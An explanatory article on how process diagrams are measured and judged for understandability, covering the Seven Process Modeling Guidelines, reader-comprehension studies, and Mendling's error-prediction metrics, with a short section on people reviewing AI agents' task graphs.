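# Understandability metrics and modeling guidelines for process diagrams, and their use in reviewing AI agents' task graphs

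## Process diagrams and how people's understanding of them is tested

A process diagram, called a process model in the research literature, is a drawing of tasks joined by arrows and routing symbols that show every order in which the process may run. Companies use these diagrams to document how staff handle an order or a loan, to redesign that work, and to specify the software that supports it. Since about 2006, researchers have measured which properties of a diagram are associated with faults in its logic and with mistakes by its readers. *Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)* (Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst, 2010) condensed the findings into seven short rules for people who draw the diagrams. The same questions arise for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a job and carries it out with tools. Some agents write their plan as a graph of tasks, and a person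 may want to check that graph before the agent runs it.

### A small diagram

The diagram below shows how a delivery company might handle a claim for a damaged parcel. It has eight tasks: A, record the claim; B, check the papers; C, request missing papers; D, inspect the parcel; E, check the insurance policy; F, pay; G, refuse; H, close the file.

```

/-> D ->\            /-> F ->\
start -> A -> XOR1 -> B -> XOR2 -> AND1         AND2 -> XOR3         XOR4 -> H -> end
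                  \<- C <-/            \-> E ->/            \-> G ->/
```

Each arrow is an arc. "Start" and "end" are events, which are things that happen rather than work that somebody does. Here they are the arrival of a claim and its settlement. The symbols marked AND and XOR are connectors, where one path splits into several or several paths join into one.

AND1 is an AND-split, so both branches after it run, at the same time or in either order. AND2, the matching AND-join, lets the process continue only when both have finished. Exactly one branch runs after XOR3, and the process continues past XOR4 once that branch finishes. The diagram has no OR connectors, the third type. If an OR pair replaced AND1 and AND2, the company could inspect the parcel, check the policy or do both, depending on the claim. The OR-join would then have to wait for every branch that had started to finish, and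 a reader could identify those branches only by looking back through the diagram.

The part from AND1 to AND2 is a block because it has one entry and one exit, and its split and join are of the same type. XOR3 and XOR4 enclose another block. B and C are in a loop, where the join (XOR1) comes before the split (XOR2). If papers are missing, the claim goes from XOR2 through C back to XOR1, and the company checks the papers again.

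Most early studies used Event-driven Process Chains (EPCs), while Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) dominates today. *Cognitive Factors in Process Model Comprehension* (Möller, Winter and Reichert, 2025) reviewed 41 empirical studies, of which 29 used BPMN alone. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa (2015) match the functions, events and connectors of an EPC to the activities, events and gateways of BPMN. But an EPC also has an event on each branch after an XOR- or OR-split, which states the condition for taking that branch. The claims diagram has 16 elements (tasks, events and connectors) and 18 arcs in BPMN. An EPC of the same process would need at least four more events, two after XOR2 and two after XOR3, but no more tasks. A size limit derived from EPC data would therefore need adjusting for BPMN.

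### Formal errors and comprehension errors

Suppose the diagram closes the choice between paying and refusing with an AND-join instead of XOR4. XOR3 starts only one of the two branches, so if the company pays, F finishes but G never starts. The join needs both to finish, so the process gets stuck there and nobody closes the file.

This is a deadlock. The Object Management Group (OMG), which publishes the BPMN standard, defines deadlock using tokens, imaginary markers that travel along the arcs as the process runs. A process is deadlocked when a token sits on an arc and can never be removed. *Lack of Synchronization*, an example page for the drawing tool BPMN Sketch Miner, shows the opposite mismatch, in which two parallel tasks lead to an XOR-join and the next task runs twice. If AND2 were an XOR-join, a claim would arrive at XOR3 once after the inspection and once after the policy check,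 and the company could both pay it and refuse it.

Faults like these are formal errors, which lie in the diagram's logic regardless of who reads it, and software can find them. Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis on Demand*, checked 735 diagrams from financial services, telecommunications and other industries, and found that a check took a few milliseconds. In *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models*, Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues (2024) present a tool that finds faults, explains them to the person drawing the diagram and suggests repairs.

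A comprehension error is a reader's mistake, such as concluding from the correct claims diagram that the company may pay before it has checked the policy. Researchers often conflate comprehension errors with formal errors in the diagram, since size and complexity are plausible causes of both, but the evidence for each is separate. Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst (2007), in *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics*, looked for formal errors in 2,003 EPCs from practice and explicitly excluded human understanding. Their findings concern people who draw diagrams, and applying them to people who read diagrams requires a further argument.

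A reviewer should worry mainly about comprehension errors, because software can find formal errors almost at once but cannot tell whether the diagram describes the process the company wants. If AND1 and AND2 in the claims diagram were changed to XOR connectors, a checker would report no errors, because every claim would still reach the end. But the company would then either inspect the parcel or check the policy, never both, and would pay for some parcels it never insured. To catch this, a person has to know the business and read the diagram correctly. *Comprehension of Procedural Visual Business Process Models* (Figl, 2017), a review of the field, uses standard terms for this distinction: syntactic quality is how well a diagram follows its notation, semantic quality is how well it matches the real process, and pragmatic quality is how well people understand it. The altered diagram has poor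 semantic quality, which a reviewer will notice only if its pragmatic quality is good.

### Four kinds of question

Experimenters can't observe understanding directly, so they ask participants questions about the diagram. In most studies, participants can see the diagram while they answer, so the questions test reading rather than memory. The usual questions are about four relations: order, concurrency, exclusiveness and repetition.

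In *Cognitive Complexity in Business Process Modeling*, Figl and Laue (2011) asked 199 business students about all four. The students read four diagrams of 21 tasks each and marked eight statements per diagram as right, wrong or "I don't know". The table applies the same kinds of statement to the claims diagram. Its last two columns give the students' results on the original diagrams, with perceived difficulty rated from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

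| Relation | Statement about the claims diagram | True? | Correct answers | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | If E and F both run for a claim, E finishes before F starts. | Yes | 85% | 3.08 |
| Concurrency | D and E can run at the same time. | Yes | 83% | 3.20 |
| Repetition | B can run more often than A. | Yes | 71% | 3.58 |
| Exclusiveness | F and G can both run for one claim. | No | 70% | 3.19 |

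(The study's running text puts order at 80%, which would place it just below concurrency.) The differences in correct answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), so the ranking is tentative.

A hasty reader can misjudge exclusiveness when the choice is inside a loop. C and D lie on different branches after XOR2, but any claim that first arrives with papers missing and later passes the check goes through both, because C leads back into the loop and the claim reaches XOR2 again. One of Figl and Laue's diagrams also had an exclusive choice inside a loop, and 76% of the participants gave the wrong answer. The researchers suppose that these readers looked at the choice and ignored what surrounded it.

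The wording of a question can change its answer. Melcher and Seese (2008), in *Towards Validating Prediction Systems for Process Understandability*, define the first three relations so that each pair of tasks has exactly one correct answer: the relation holds in no run, in some runs, or in every run. By their definition, "E ends before F starts" holds only in some runs, because F never happens when the company refuses. The statement in the table is always true because it begins with "if E and F both run". For concurrency, they count a task as active from the moment it could start rather than when somebody starts it, so D and E overlap in every run, even if a single clerk does one after the other.

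Repetition concerns a single task and has four possible answers, all of which occur in the claims diagram. Task A runs exactly once, F at most once, B at least once, and C any number of times, including none.

These definitions also determine how many questions can be asked about a diagram. With n tasks there are n(n − 1) questions about order, n(n − 1)/2 each about concurrency and exclusiveness, and n about repetition, for a total of 2n² − n. The claims diagram has eight tasks and so allows 120 questions, while a diagram with 25 tasks allows 1,225. No experiment includes them all, so a reader's result depends partly on which ones the experimenter picks.

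### Correctness, time and perceived difficulty

Figl sorts the measures of comprehension into three groups: correctness, time taken, and perceived difficulty. The comprehension score measures correctness as the share of questions a reader gets right or the number of points earned. Perceived difficulty is the reader's own rating of how hard the task was. Some researchers also measure the reader's confidence in each answer.

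How difficult people find a question or diagram doesn't always match how accurately they answer. In the table above, students did as badly on exclusiveness as on repetition, yet they rated exclusiveness no harder than concurrency, where they did much better. Some of them evidently answered wrongly without finding the question hard. One of the two exclusiveness statements turned out to be ambiguous, but it drew no more wrong answers than the other. Melcher and Seese describe an earlier experiment by Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso in which 73 students rated the difficulty of 12 diagrams and answered questions about each. The ratings and scores were only loosely related. Figl also reports a comparison in which people found diagrams on paper easier to understand than the same diagrams on a website, with no detectable difference in how accurately they answered.

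A reviewer's remark that a diagram was easy to follow is weak evidence that the reviewer understood it. Speed is also ambiguous, since a quick approval may come from a clear diagram or a careless reading. Correctness is the measure closest to what an organization wants from a review, but unlike the other two, it requires somebody to write questions and mark the answers.

### Why size and complexity might matter

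The usual explanation starts from working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. According to cognitive load theory, comprehension suffers when a task demands more than this store can hold. The demand depends only partly on the number of symbols. A reader can take a long chain of tasks one at a time, but has to consider several elements together when the meaning of one depends on the others.

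A reader can see that D and E may run together by looking at one block. To relate E to F, the reader must leave that block, remember that both its branches had to finish, and enter the next one. Figl and Laue measured this as a distance between two tasks, which grows with the number of blocks a reader must leave and enter to get from one to the other. The distance is 1 for D and E and 3 for E and F. Greater distance was associated with fewer correct answers and, more strongly, with higher perceived difficulty. All their diagrams had the same number of tasks, so total size cannot explain these results.

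Size matters because related symbols can be farther apart in a larger diagram. AND1 and AND2 are one task apart, so a reader can see both at once. In a diagram of eighty tasks, the join may be on another page, and the reader has to remember what type of split opened the block or go back and look. The person drawing the diagram has the same problem. Mendling and colleagues hypothesize that people lose track of how the parts of a large diagram fit together and so make errors they would have avoided in a small one. Drawing an AND-join in place of XOR4 could easily be such an error.

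The explanation is plausible, and nearly everybody in the field relies on it. Möller and colleagues found 37 empirical studies that drew on a theory from cognitive psychology, and all 37 used cognitive load theory. Direct evidence is scarcer, since only 19 of the studies in their review took any physical measurement (18 tracked eye movements and one recorded skin conductance). Researchers mostly infer cognitive load from the same mistakes and ratings that it is supposed to explain.

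### The task graph of an AI agent

An AI agent's task graph is a simpler diagram that shows only tasks and the dependencies between them. In *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each task is one call to a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, and an arc means that the later task uses the earlier one's output. A task may start once all its predecessors have finished. *GAP* (2025) has a similar scheme, in which two tasks can run in parallel if no arc connects them (strictly, no chain of arcs may connect them either). Every split is thus an AND-split, every join is an AND-join, and there are no loops. The deadlock described above cannot occur, and each task runs exactly once as long as nothing fails, so a reviewer only has to answer questions about order and concurrency, the two kinds that Figl and Laue's students answered best. However, much of the claims process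 cannot be drawn this way, because requesting papers and refusing a claim both depend on what the company finds out along the way. Actual agents often need such choices. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, draws a bug-fixing job in which the agent tries two patches and keeps whichever works, and describes a widely used framework, LangGraph, in which the model's output determines at run time which arc to follow. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) includes a system, AFlow, whose plans contain branches and loops. Many agents have no graph to review, because the model picks the next step as it goes along, as it does in 42 of the 70 open-source projects that Wei examined.

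## The seven guidelines applied to one diagram

A company that documents its processes may have hundreds or thousands of diagrams, many drawn by people who only occasionally make them. Mendling and colleagues wrote the seven guidelines for these casual modelers, citing error rates of 10% to 20% in industrial collections of diagrams. Existing quality frameworks listed goals such as clarity and relevance but offered beginners no guidance on what to change. Practitioners had published more concrete tips but supported them with little more than anecdotes.

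The table lists the guidelines and the evidence the paper cites for each. A connector's degree is the number of arcs entering and leaving it.

| No. | Guideline | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use as few elements as possible | Formal errors; tests of readers |
| 2 | Keep the degree of each element low | Formal errors; tests of readers |
| 3 | Use one start event and one end event | Formal errors; most workflow software requires it |
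| 4 | Make the diagram as structured as possible, so that every split has a matching join of the same type | Formal errors; tests of readers |
| 5 | Avoid OR connectors | Formal errors; the OR-join's meaning is ambiguous |
| 6 | Label tasks with a verb and an object, as in "Inform complainant" | People's ratings of labels |
| 7 | Split up a diagram with more than 50 elements | Formal errors |

Tests of how well people understand a diagram support only guidelines 1, 2 and 4. The evidence for guidelines 3, 5 and 7 comes mainly from studies of formal errors, which did not test readers.

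### A complaint procedure, redrawn

The paper's example is an EPC that staff at a Dutch government agency drew of their own complaint procedure. Complaints arrive by telephone, at the desk or by letter. Staff register each one and may refer it to someone else inside or outside the agency. An internal referral goes on the incident agenda, while an external one requires a telephone confirmation. In both cases staff also archive the referral and then inform the complainant. If no referral is necessary, they analyze the complaint, contact the complainant and archive the case, with an optional follow-up.

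The first change was to remove redundant events. The original diagram alternates strictly between events and tasks, which many people take to be a rule of EPCs, so an event called "Complaint must be archived" comes just before the task of archiving it. Removing ten such events left only those at the start and end.

The next change replaced an XOR connector of degree six with three connectors. Three arcs had entered the original from the registration tasks, and three had left it for internal referral, external referral and analysis. In the new version, one connector joins the three incoming paths, another separates referral from analysis, and a third separates internal from external referral. The new version also merges the three start events into one, "Customer has complaint", and the two end events into "Complaint closed". Each merger required an extra XOR connector.

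The referral branches needed more thought. In the listing below, a connector that appears on several lines is a single connector with several arcs.

```
Original
refer internally -> AND1 -> put on agenda -> XOR1 -> AND3 -> inform complainant
                    AND1 -> XOR2 -> archive -> AND3
refer externally -> AND2 -> confirm -> XOR1
                    AND2 -> XOR2

Redrawn
refer internally -> AND1 -> put on agenda -> AND2 -> XOR1 -> inform complainant
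                    AND1 -> archive -> AND2
refer externally -> AND3 -> confirm -> AND4 -> XOR1
                    AND3 -> archive -> AND4
```

The agency's staff had drawn the archiving task once and connected both kinds of referral to it. This kept the number of tasks down, but it tangled the paths and left neither AND-split with its own join. In the revised diagram, each kind of referral has its own block, and the archiving task appears twice.

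On the analysis side, three paths led into an OR-join: one from archiving, one from the follow-up, and one that skipped the follow-up. Only the follow-up was optional, so an XOR-join could merge the last two paths and an AND-join could then wait for the archiving. Finally, the labels were reworded. For example, "Complaint to be written down with form AZ2" became "Write down complaint". Guideline 7 didn't apply because the diagram already had fewer than 50 elements.

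The total fell from 37 elements to 31. The table shows how each change contributed.

| Change (guideline) | Elements removed or added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | | 37 |
| Delete redundant events (1) | −10 events | 27 |
| Divide the connector of degree six (2) | +2 connectors, +1 task | 30 |
| Merge starts and ends (3) | −3 events, +2 connectors | 29 |
| Nest the referral branches (4) | +1 task | 30 |
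| Replace the OR-join (5) | +1 connector | 31 |
| Reword the labels (6) | none | 31 |

All of the net reduction came from deleting events that BPMN would not have needed. A BPMN version of the original would have grown from about 27 elements to 31. The example shows that the guidelines can make a diagram more orderly, but it is poor evidence that they make one smaller.

Mendling and colleagues state that the old and new diagrams have the same behavior. Imagine one clerk following the original and another following the new version. Whenever the first clerk can do a task, the second can do it too, and vice versa, whatever route the complaint takes. The comparison ignores differences in wording and steps in which nobody does anything, such as passing a redundant event. (The new version also has a task called "Refer customer", between the two splits, which the original lacks. It has to count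 as one of these empty steps.)

Two diagrams can have the same behavior in this sense and still give a reader different information. One of the deleted events, "Complaint at appropriate place", gave the condition for analyzing a complaint instead of referring it. The new version shows the choice without the condition. It also no longer shows that the clerk writes a complaint down when the customer is at the desk, which a separate start event used to show. The authors acknowledge that shorter labels may drop essential details, and leave the modeler to decide what the diagram's purpose requires. They believe their version is easier to understand, but did not test the two versions on readers.

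They also concede the more basic limit that the guidelines cover only how a diagram presents its content, not whether the content is right. The faulty version of the parcel-claims diagram, with XOR connectors in place of AND1 and AND2, would follow the seven guidelines as well as the correct one.

### Conflicts between the guidelines

As the complaint example shows, nesting branches and lowering the degree of connectors can both add elements, contrary to guideline 1. Avoiding OR can add even more. Suppose the delivery company may inspect the parcel, check the policy or do both. With OR connectors, this takes two tasks and two connectors. Without them, the diagram needs a three-way choice between inspecting, checking, and an AND block containing both, for a total of four tasks and four connectors.

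To help modelers prioritize the guidelines, the researchers held two workshops, one with seven members of a German practitioners' group and the other with 14 modelers from a consultancy in the Netherlands. The 21 participants had five years' experience on average. After the researchers explained the guidelines, each participant ranked them from 1 (most potential to improve understanding) to 7 (least), with ties allowed. The researchers added up the ranks, so a lower total means a higher priority. Structuredness came first with 58.5 points and avoiding OR came last with 104. Every guideline would have scored 84 if the participants had no overall preference.

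"Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)" suggests following the higher-ranked guideline when two conflict. Using few elements (80.5) ranks above keeping degrees low (86.5), so a modeler following this advice would split a connector only if its degree is unusually high.

The ranking is a weak basis for a rule. If one participant who ranked few elements first and low degree last had swapped the two, those guidelines' totals would have traded places exactly. The ranks are also opinions about what helps readers, and nobody compared them with readers' actual mistakes. "Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)" calls its own empirical basis small and the ranking too coarse for deciding individual conflicts. For a particular diagram, it is probably better to draw both versions and ask a colleague some questions about each.

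### Bruce Silver's objections

In *Process Modeling Euro-Style*, Bruce Silver agreed with the 2010 paper about casual modelers but disagreed with much of its advice. Silver, who wrote the handbook *BPMN Method and Style*, was not neutral, since the paper had cited Silver's ten modeling tips as an example of guidance with hardly any empirical support. Silver does agree with the paper on verb-object labels and a single start event.

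Silver's best objection is to the single end event. Separate end events show the reader the different ways a process can end. This matters particularly when a main diagram shows a whole subdiagram as one task, because the reader needs to know how that task can turn out. The best reply is that extra end events are associated with more formal errors, and that a single end suits workflow software. Merging the end events did no harm in the complaint example, since both were just labelled "End". But where the outcomes differ, as with a paid and a refused claim, Silver seems to be right. Corradini, Ferrari and colleagues (2017), in *A Guidelines Framework for Understandable BPMN Models*, recommend using separate end events for success and failure and merging only those that mean the same thing.

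Silver also expects that modelers who are told to minimize routing paths will leave out the exceptions. In principle the guidelines rule this out, because they are for choosing between diagrams with the same behavior, and leaving out a path changes the behavior. The new version kept all three routes out of the connector of degree six. But Silver is worried about what casual modelers will do, and a beginner who has only the list of seven rules would not know that the behavior has to stay the same.

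Silver grants that enforcing block structure probably reduces formal errors, but thinks only developers will put up with it. Silver uses "structured" to mean that people can view a diagram at several levels of detail. Mendling and colleagues could reply that they ask only for as much structure as possible, and that the professionals in their workshops ranked this guideline first (some already followed it). But those professionals were experienced modelers, so their approval is weak evidence that a claims manager would accept block structure.

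Silver thinks that when a process has optional parallel branches, the advice to avoid OR contradicts the advice to use few elements and few paths. The parcel example supports this, because removing the OR connectors doubles that part of the diagram from four elements to eight. The longer version is still defensible because a reader no longer has to look back to see which branches an OR-join is waiting for. Deciding whether that benefit justifies four more elements requires empirical evidence, which the ranking doesn't provide.

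The remaining disagreement is about size. Silver calls guideline 1 "a motherhood statement", which is fair if the guideline means only that modelers should delete what is redundant. Silver also wasn't sure what counts as an element under the 50-element limit, which covers tasks, events and connectors together. Silver's own limit is five to ten activities per level, which is much stricter in practice. Silver would split the redrawn complaint diagram because it has 15 tasks, but under guideline 7 it could grow by another 19 elements before reaching the limit.

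### Reviews of the evidence and longer lists

*A systematic literature review of process modeling guidelines and their empirical support* (Avila, dos Santos and colleagues, 2020) examined 793 articles and found 45 guidelines. It reports the evidence for each one and what the researchers measured, such as readers' accuracy or the probability of formal errors. An earlier round of this work, *Process Modeling Guidelines* (Avila, 2018), graded the support for each guideline. "Strong" means the effect on readers' accuracy was significant in every test, and "moderate" means it was significant in one test but not in others. "Weak" means researchers measured something other than accuracy. The table lists these grades beside the workshop ranking.

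| Guideline | Workshop total (lower = higher priority) | Avila's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Make the diagram structured | 58.5 | Moderate |
| Split up large diagrams | 73.5 | Strong, but disputed |
| Use few elements | 80.5 | Strong |
| Use verb-object labels | 84 | Weak |
| Keep degrees low | 86.5 | Strong for connectors |
| Use one start and one end | 101 | Strong for start, moderate for end |
| Avoid OR connectors | 104 | Moderate |

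The professionals' first choice thus has weaker support than the guideline they ranked fifth. But each grade reflects the most favorable evidence Avila found, and contrary results don't lower it. Structuredness is still graded "moderate" even though one study suggests that readers sometimes do better with an unstructured diagram. The grade for splitting up large diagrams is especially doubtful because, in the discussion, Avila describes the evidence in favor as moderate at best and cites strong evidence that readers understand a diagram better without subdiagrams.

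Much of this research also comes from a small group of researchers. Mendling co-wrote 26 of the 60 articles in Avila's final selection and the 2020 review. Fewer independent groups have therefore checked the results than the number of articles suggests, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

Even a well-supported guideline helps only if people can apply it. Avila, Cigana and colleagues (2019), in *An Experiment to Analyze the Use of Process Modeling Guidelines*, point out that there is little evidence on how effectively people use guidelines. In an experiment for the 2018 thesis, 13 people drew one process without guidelines and then another with a list of 23. They considered the guidelines useful but difficult to understand and use, which is some reason to prefer a list of seven.

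Corradini and colleagues drew on 89 sources to compile 50 guidelines specifically for BPMN, many of them on subjects the original seven leave out, such as layout, messages between organizations and the labeling of choices. They don't rank the guidelines, arguing that their importance depends on the modeler's field. They add numerical thresholds where possible, and their free software checks 34 of the 50 at least in part. One guideline forbids using the same connector to both join and split paths. The connector of degree six does both, so it would have broken this guideline even if its degree had been lower.

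Their size limit is 31 elements, well below the 50 in guideline 7. They take it from *Thresholds for error probability measures of business process models* (Mendling, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2012) and describe it as the point beyond which diagrams become difficult to understand. But that study derived its thresholds from formal errors in about 2,000 diagrams, not from tests of readers.

Corradini and colleagues ran their software on 11,294 BPMN diagrams from a public repository. Every diagram broke at least five guidelines, and the average was about eight. The most common violation, found in 97% of the diagrams, was a task without a written description, which breaks a rule the researchers had added themselves. On average, 13% of diagrams with 5 to 15 elements broke any given guideline, compared with 38% of those with 101 to 150. The researchers take this as confirmation that size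 makes diagrams harder to understand. But no readers took part, and a single violation counted as breaking a guideline, so a large diagram would score worse simply because it has more places to break one.

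## Measuring a diagram and predicting whether it contains errors

Researchers have more often judged diagrams by computing metrics, which are numbers that describe a diagram's structure, than by counting broken guidelines, which is a crude method. They have tested whether faulty diagrams score differently from correct ones. *An Experimental Outlook on Quality Metrics for Process Modelling*, a 2023 review, lists more than forty metrics. Some come from software engineering, including a 1976 measure of the complexity of computer programs. The review lists two different metrics called structuredness, so anyone who reuses a threshold has to check which formula it belongs to.

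### Ten metrics and a loan request

In *Metrics for Process Models*, Mendling (2008) calculates a set of metrics for an EPC of a bank's loan process. In the listing below, events are in parentheses, and a connector that appears on several lines is the same connector each time.

```
(requested) -> record request -> (recorded) -> XOR1 -> assess risk -> XOR2
XOR2 -> (risk negative) -> check client -> XOR3
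XOR3 -> (client positive) -> XOR1
XOR3 -> (client negative) -> reject request -> (rejected)
XOR2 -> XOR4
XOR4 -> (risk positive) -> XOR5
XOR4 -> (new client) -> AND1 -> XOR5
AND1 -> analyze requirements -> (analyzed) -> OR1
XOR5 -> set up contract -> (set up) -> AND2 -> sign contract -> (completed)
AND2 -> OR1 -> offer further products
```

The bank records the request and assesses the risk. If the assessment is negative, it checks the client, and then either assesses the risk again or rejects the request. Otherwise it sets up a contract, and for a new client it also analyzes the client's requirements. It then signs the contract and offers further products. (That last step is a link to another diagram, but Mendling counts it as a task.)

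The diagram has 27 elements (11 events, 8 tasks and 8 connectors) and 29 arcs. In the table, N is the number of elements and A is the number of arcs.

| Metric | Formula | Loan diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Size | N | 27 |
| Diameter | Arcs on the longest path from a start to an end | 14 |
| Arcs per element | A / N | 29/27 = 1.074 |
| Density | A / (N(N − 1)) | 29/702 = 0.041 |
| Separability | Cut elements / (N − 2) | 11/25 = 0.440 |
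| Structuredness | 1 − N′/N, where N′ is the size after reduction | 1 − 12/27 = 0.556 |
| Connector mismatch | For each connector type, the difference between branches leaving splits and branches entering joins; then the sum | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 |
| Connector heterogeneity | −Σ p log₃ p, where p is each connector type's share | 0.819 |
| Cyclicity | Elements on a loop / N | 7/27 = 0.259 |
| Control-flow complexity | 1 for each AND-split, n for each XOR-split, 2ⁿ − 1 for each OR-split, where n is its number of branches | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 |

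A cut element is one whose removal would break the diagram into pieces. Deleting "record request", for example, would leave the start event on its own. In a straight chain, every element between the start and the end is a cut element, so separability is 1. Separability falls when a diagram has alternative routes between the same points.

Structuredness depends on how far the diagram can shrink. The first step deletes every element with a single arc in and a single arc out. The next replaces each block with a plain arc, and the two steps repeat until nothing more will go. In the loan diagram the first step deletes 15 elements and leaves 12: the eight connectors, the start and the three ends. There the reduction stops. XOR4 and XOR5 look like a pair, but AND1 sits on one of the branches between them and sends another path out to OR1. The loop isn't a block either, because a claim on the bank's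 attention can leave it at XOR2 or at XOR3. (Mendling prints the calculation as 1 − 15/27, which would be 0.444. The published result, 0.556, is the right one.)

The mismatch of 8 comes from all three connector types. Three XOR-splits send out six branches and two XOR-joins take in four, a difference of 2. The two AND-splits have no AND-join at all, which adds 4, and the OR-join has no OR-split, which adds 2. (Mendling's written formula uses all the arcs at each connector and would give 12, but the published values count only branches.)

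Heterogeneity is 0 if every connector has the same type and 1 if the three types are equally common. The loan diagram scores high because it has five XORs, two ANDs and an OR.

Two of the ten metrics have serious flaws. Density is the number of arcs per element divided by N − 1, where N is the number of elements. Most diagrams have about as many arcs as elements, so density is close to 1/N and mostly measures how small a diagram is. Mendling compares two diagrams of similar shape; the one with 8 elements has a density of 0.125, and the one with 18 has a density of 0.056. Control-flow complexity, which Jorge Cardoso proposed in 2005, gives too much weight to OR-splits. An OR-split with ten branches adds 1,023 to the total, while an AND-split with ten branches adds 1.

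### Errors in 2,003 industrial diagrams

In their 2007 study, Mendling and colleagues examined which metrics are associated with errors in 2,003 EPCs drawn by practitioners. They computed the metrics for each EPC and checked it for errors with software. A diagram passed if it could reach a proper end from every state it could get into. One program simplified the diagrams with reduction rules and recorded any errors it found along the way. It couldn't fully reduce 156 of them, so a second program checked every state those diagrams could reach. Together, the programs found errors in 215 diagrams, or 10.7%.

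| Collection | Origin | Diagrams | Faulty | Error rate | Average size | Average structuredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Processes supported by SAP's business software, version of 2000 | 604 | 126 | 20.9% | 20.7 | 0.83 |
| Services | German reengineering project, late 1990s | 381 | 37 | 9.7% | 22.1 | 0.90 |
| Finance | Austrian documentation project | 935 | 31 | 3.3% | 19.5 | 0.90 |
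| Consulting | Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% | 27.6 | 0.81 |

The SAP and finance diagrams are about equally large on average, yet the SAP error rate is six times as high, so average size cannot explain why error rates differ so much between collections. Mendling and colleagues suggest that the finance diagrams have fewer errors because they are more structured. That fits three of the collections, but the services diagrams are on average as structured as the finance diagrams and have three times their error rate. The finance diagrams also mix connector types less (average heterogeneity is 0.15, against 0.31 in services) and have fewer starts and ends. The modelers' training and software may also have mattered, but the study did not compare them.

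Size matters more when one compares individual diagrams. The faulty ones averaged 43 elements and 12 connectors, and the correct ones 18 elements and 3 connectors. More than half of the diagrams with over 48 elements were faulty, a threshold close to the limit in guideline 7. Every metric except density differed between faulty and correct diagrams in the direction the researchers had expected. They had expected faulty diagrams to be denser, but the faulty ones were less dense because they were larger.

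### A formula for the probability of an error

These comparisons take one metric at a time, and the metrics overlap. To combine them, Mendling and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up the metrics, each multiplied by a coefficient, and converts the total (the logit) into a probability. A stepwise procedure chose the metrics by adding, at each step, the one that most improved the fit. It ended with seven:

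```
logit = 4.008 × (arcs per element) + 0.094 × mismatch + 3.409 × cyclicity
        − 2.338 × separability − 9.957 × structuredness
        + 3.003 × heterogeneity + 0.064 × diameter

probability of an error = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))
```

The researchers predict an error when the logit is above 0, which corresponds to a probability above 50%. The calculation for the loan diagram follows.

| Metric | Value | Coefficient | Product |
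|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs per element | 1.074 | 4.008 | 4.305 |
| Mismatch | 8 | 0.094 | 0.752 |
| Cyclicity | 0.259 | 3.409 | 0.883 |
| Separability | 0.440 | −2.338 | −1.029 |
| Structuredness | 0.556 | −9.957 | −5.536 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.819 | 3.003 | 2.459 |
| Diameter | 14 | 0.064 | 0.896 |
| Logit | | | 2.730 |

The predicted probability of an error is about 94%, which is high for a diagram of only 27 elements. If structuredness were 1 and everything else stayed the same, it would be about 16%. But that diagram is impossible, because in a fully structured diagram every split has a join of its own type, so the mismatch must be 0. Setting the mismatch to 0 as well lowers the probability to about 8%. Rebuilding the branches as blocks would also change the number of connectors, the mix of types and the longest path. A modeler can therefore use the formula to compare two finished diagrams,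 but not to estimate the effect of one isolated change.

The loan diagram is correct, so the 94% is a false alarm. Mendling's software checked all the diagram's possible states and found that the process stops in only two places, one after a rejection and one after an acceptance, and both are proper endings.

The formula can also miss an obvious error, because it is based on what faulty diagrams tend to look like and doesn't check whether the process can get stuck. If an AND-join replaces XOR4 in the parcel-claims diagram, every claim that reaches the decision to pay or refuse ends in a deadlock. The rest of the diagram is still neatly nested, so structuredness only drops to 0.75, and the mismatch is 4. The predicted probability of an error is about 40%, which counts as "no error". (The formula was fitted to EPCs and this diagram is in BPMN, but adding the four missing events lowers the probability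 slightly.)

### Which metrics matter most

Mendling and colleagues conclude that structuredness is the most important metric because it has by far the largest coefficient. This inference isn't safe, since the metrics have different scales. Structuredness cannot exceed 1, while mismatch can easily reach 10, so mismatch may have a large effect even with a small coefficient. A fairer comparison multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the metric's average in faulty diagrams and its average in correct ones.

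| Metric | Average, correct | Average, faulty | Effect of the difference on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuredness | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.99 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.22 | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| Mismatch | 2.54 | 9.71 | 0.67 |
| Separability | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Diameter | 10.63 | 18.25 | 0.49 |
| Arcs per element | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| Cyclicity | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Structuredness still ranks first, with heterogeneity close behind. Mismatch, which the researchers thought might matter little, ranks third, while arcs per element drops from second to sixth.

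Part of the link between structuredness and errors follows from logic. A diagram made entirely of matched blocks, with XOR connectors for its loops, cannot deadlock, even if the person who drew it was confused. Some workflow systems accept only structured diagrams for this reason. So the result is good evidence that block structure prevents formal errors, but weaker evidence that it does so by making diagrams easier to think about. Testing whether it helps readers requires experiments with readers.

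The formula does not include the number of elements, even though faulty diagrams were more than twice as large. Diameter and mismatch both tend to grow with size, so once they were in the formula, the number of elements probably added little. Its absence doesn't mean that size is harmless. When Mendling took out all seven metrics and ran the procedure again, the new formula included size, density and sequentiality (the share of arcs that don't touch a connector).

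Diameter is an imperfect substitute for size, however. The formula predicts an error in a straight chain of tasks once the chain reaches 131 elements, although a chain has no connectors and so cannot deadlock. Such a chain is much longer than nearly any diagram in the sample, and the formula is unreliable at that length.

### How good the predictions are

The formula correctly classified 95.2% of 1,974 diagrams, after Mendling and colleagues left out 29 that broke the basic rules of the notation. Because only 213 of the 1,974 contained errors, always guessing "no error" would have been right 89.2% of the time. The formula reduced the number of wrong answers from 213 to 95. It flagged 155 of the faulty diagrams and 37 that had no errors, so about one warning in five was wrong.

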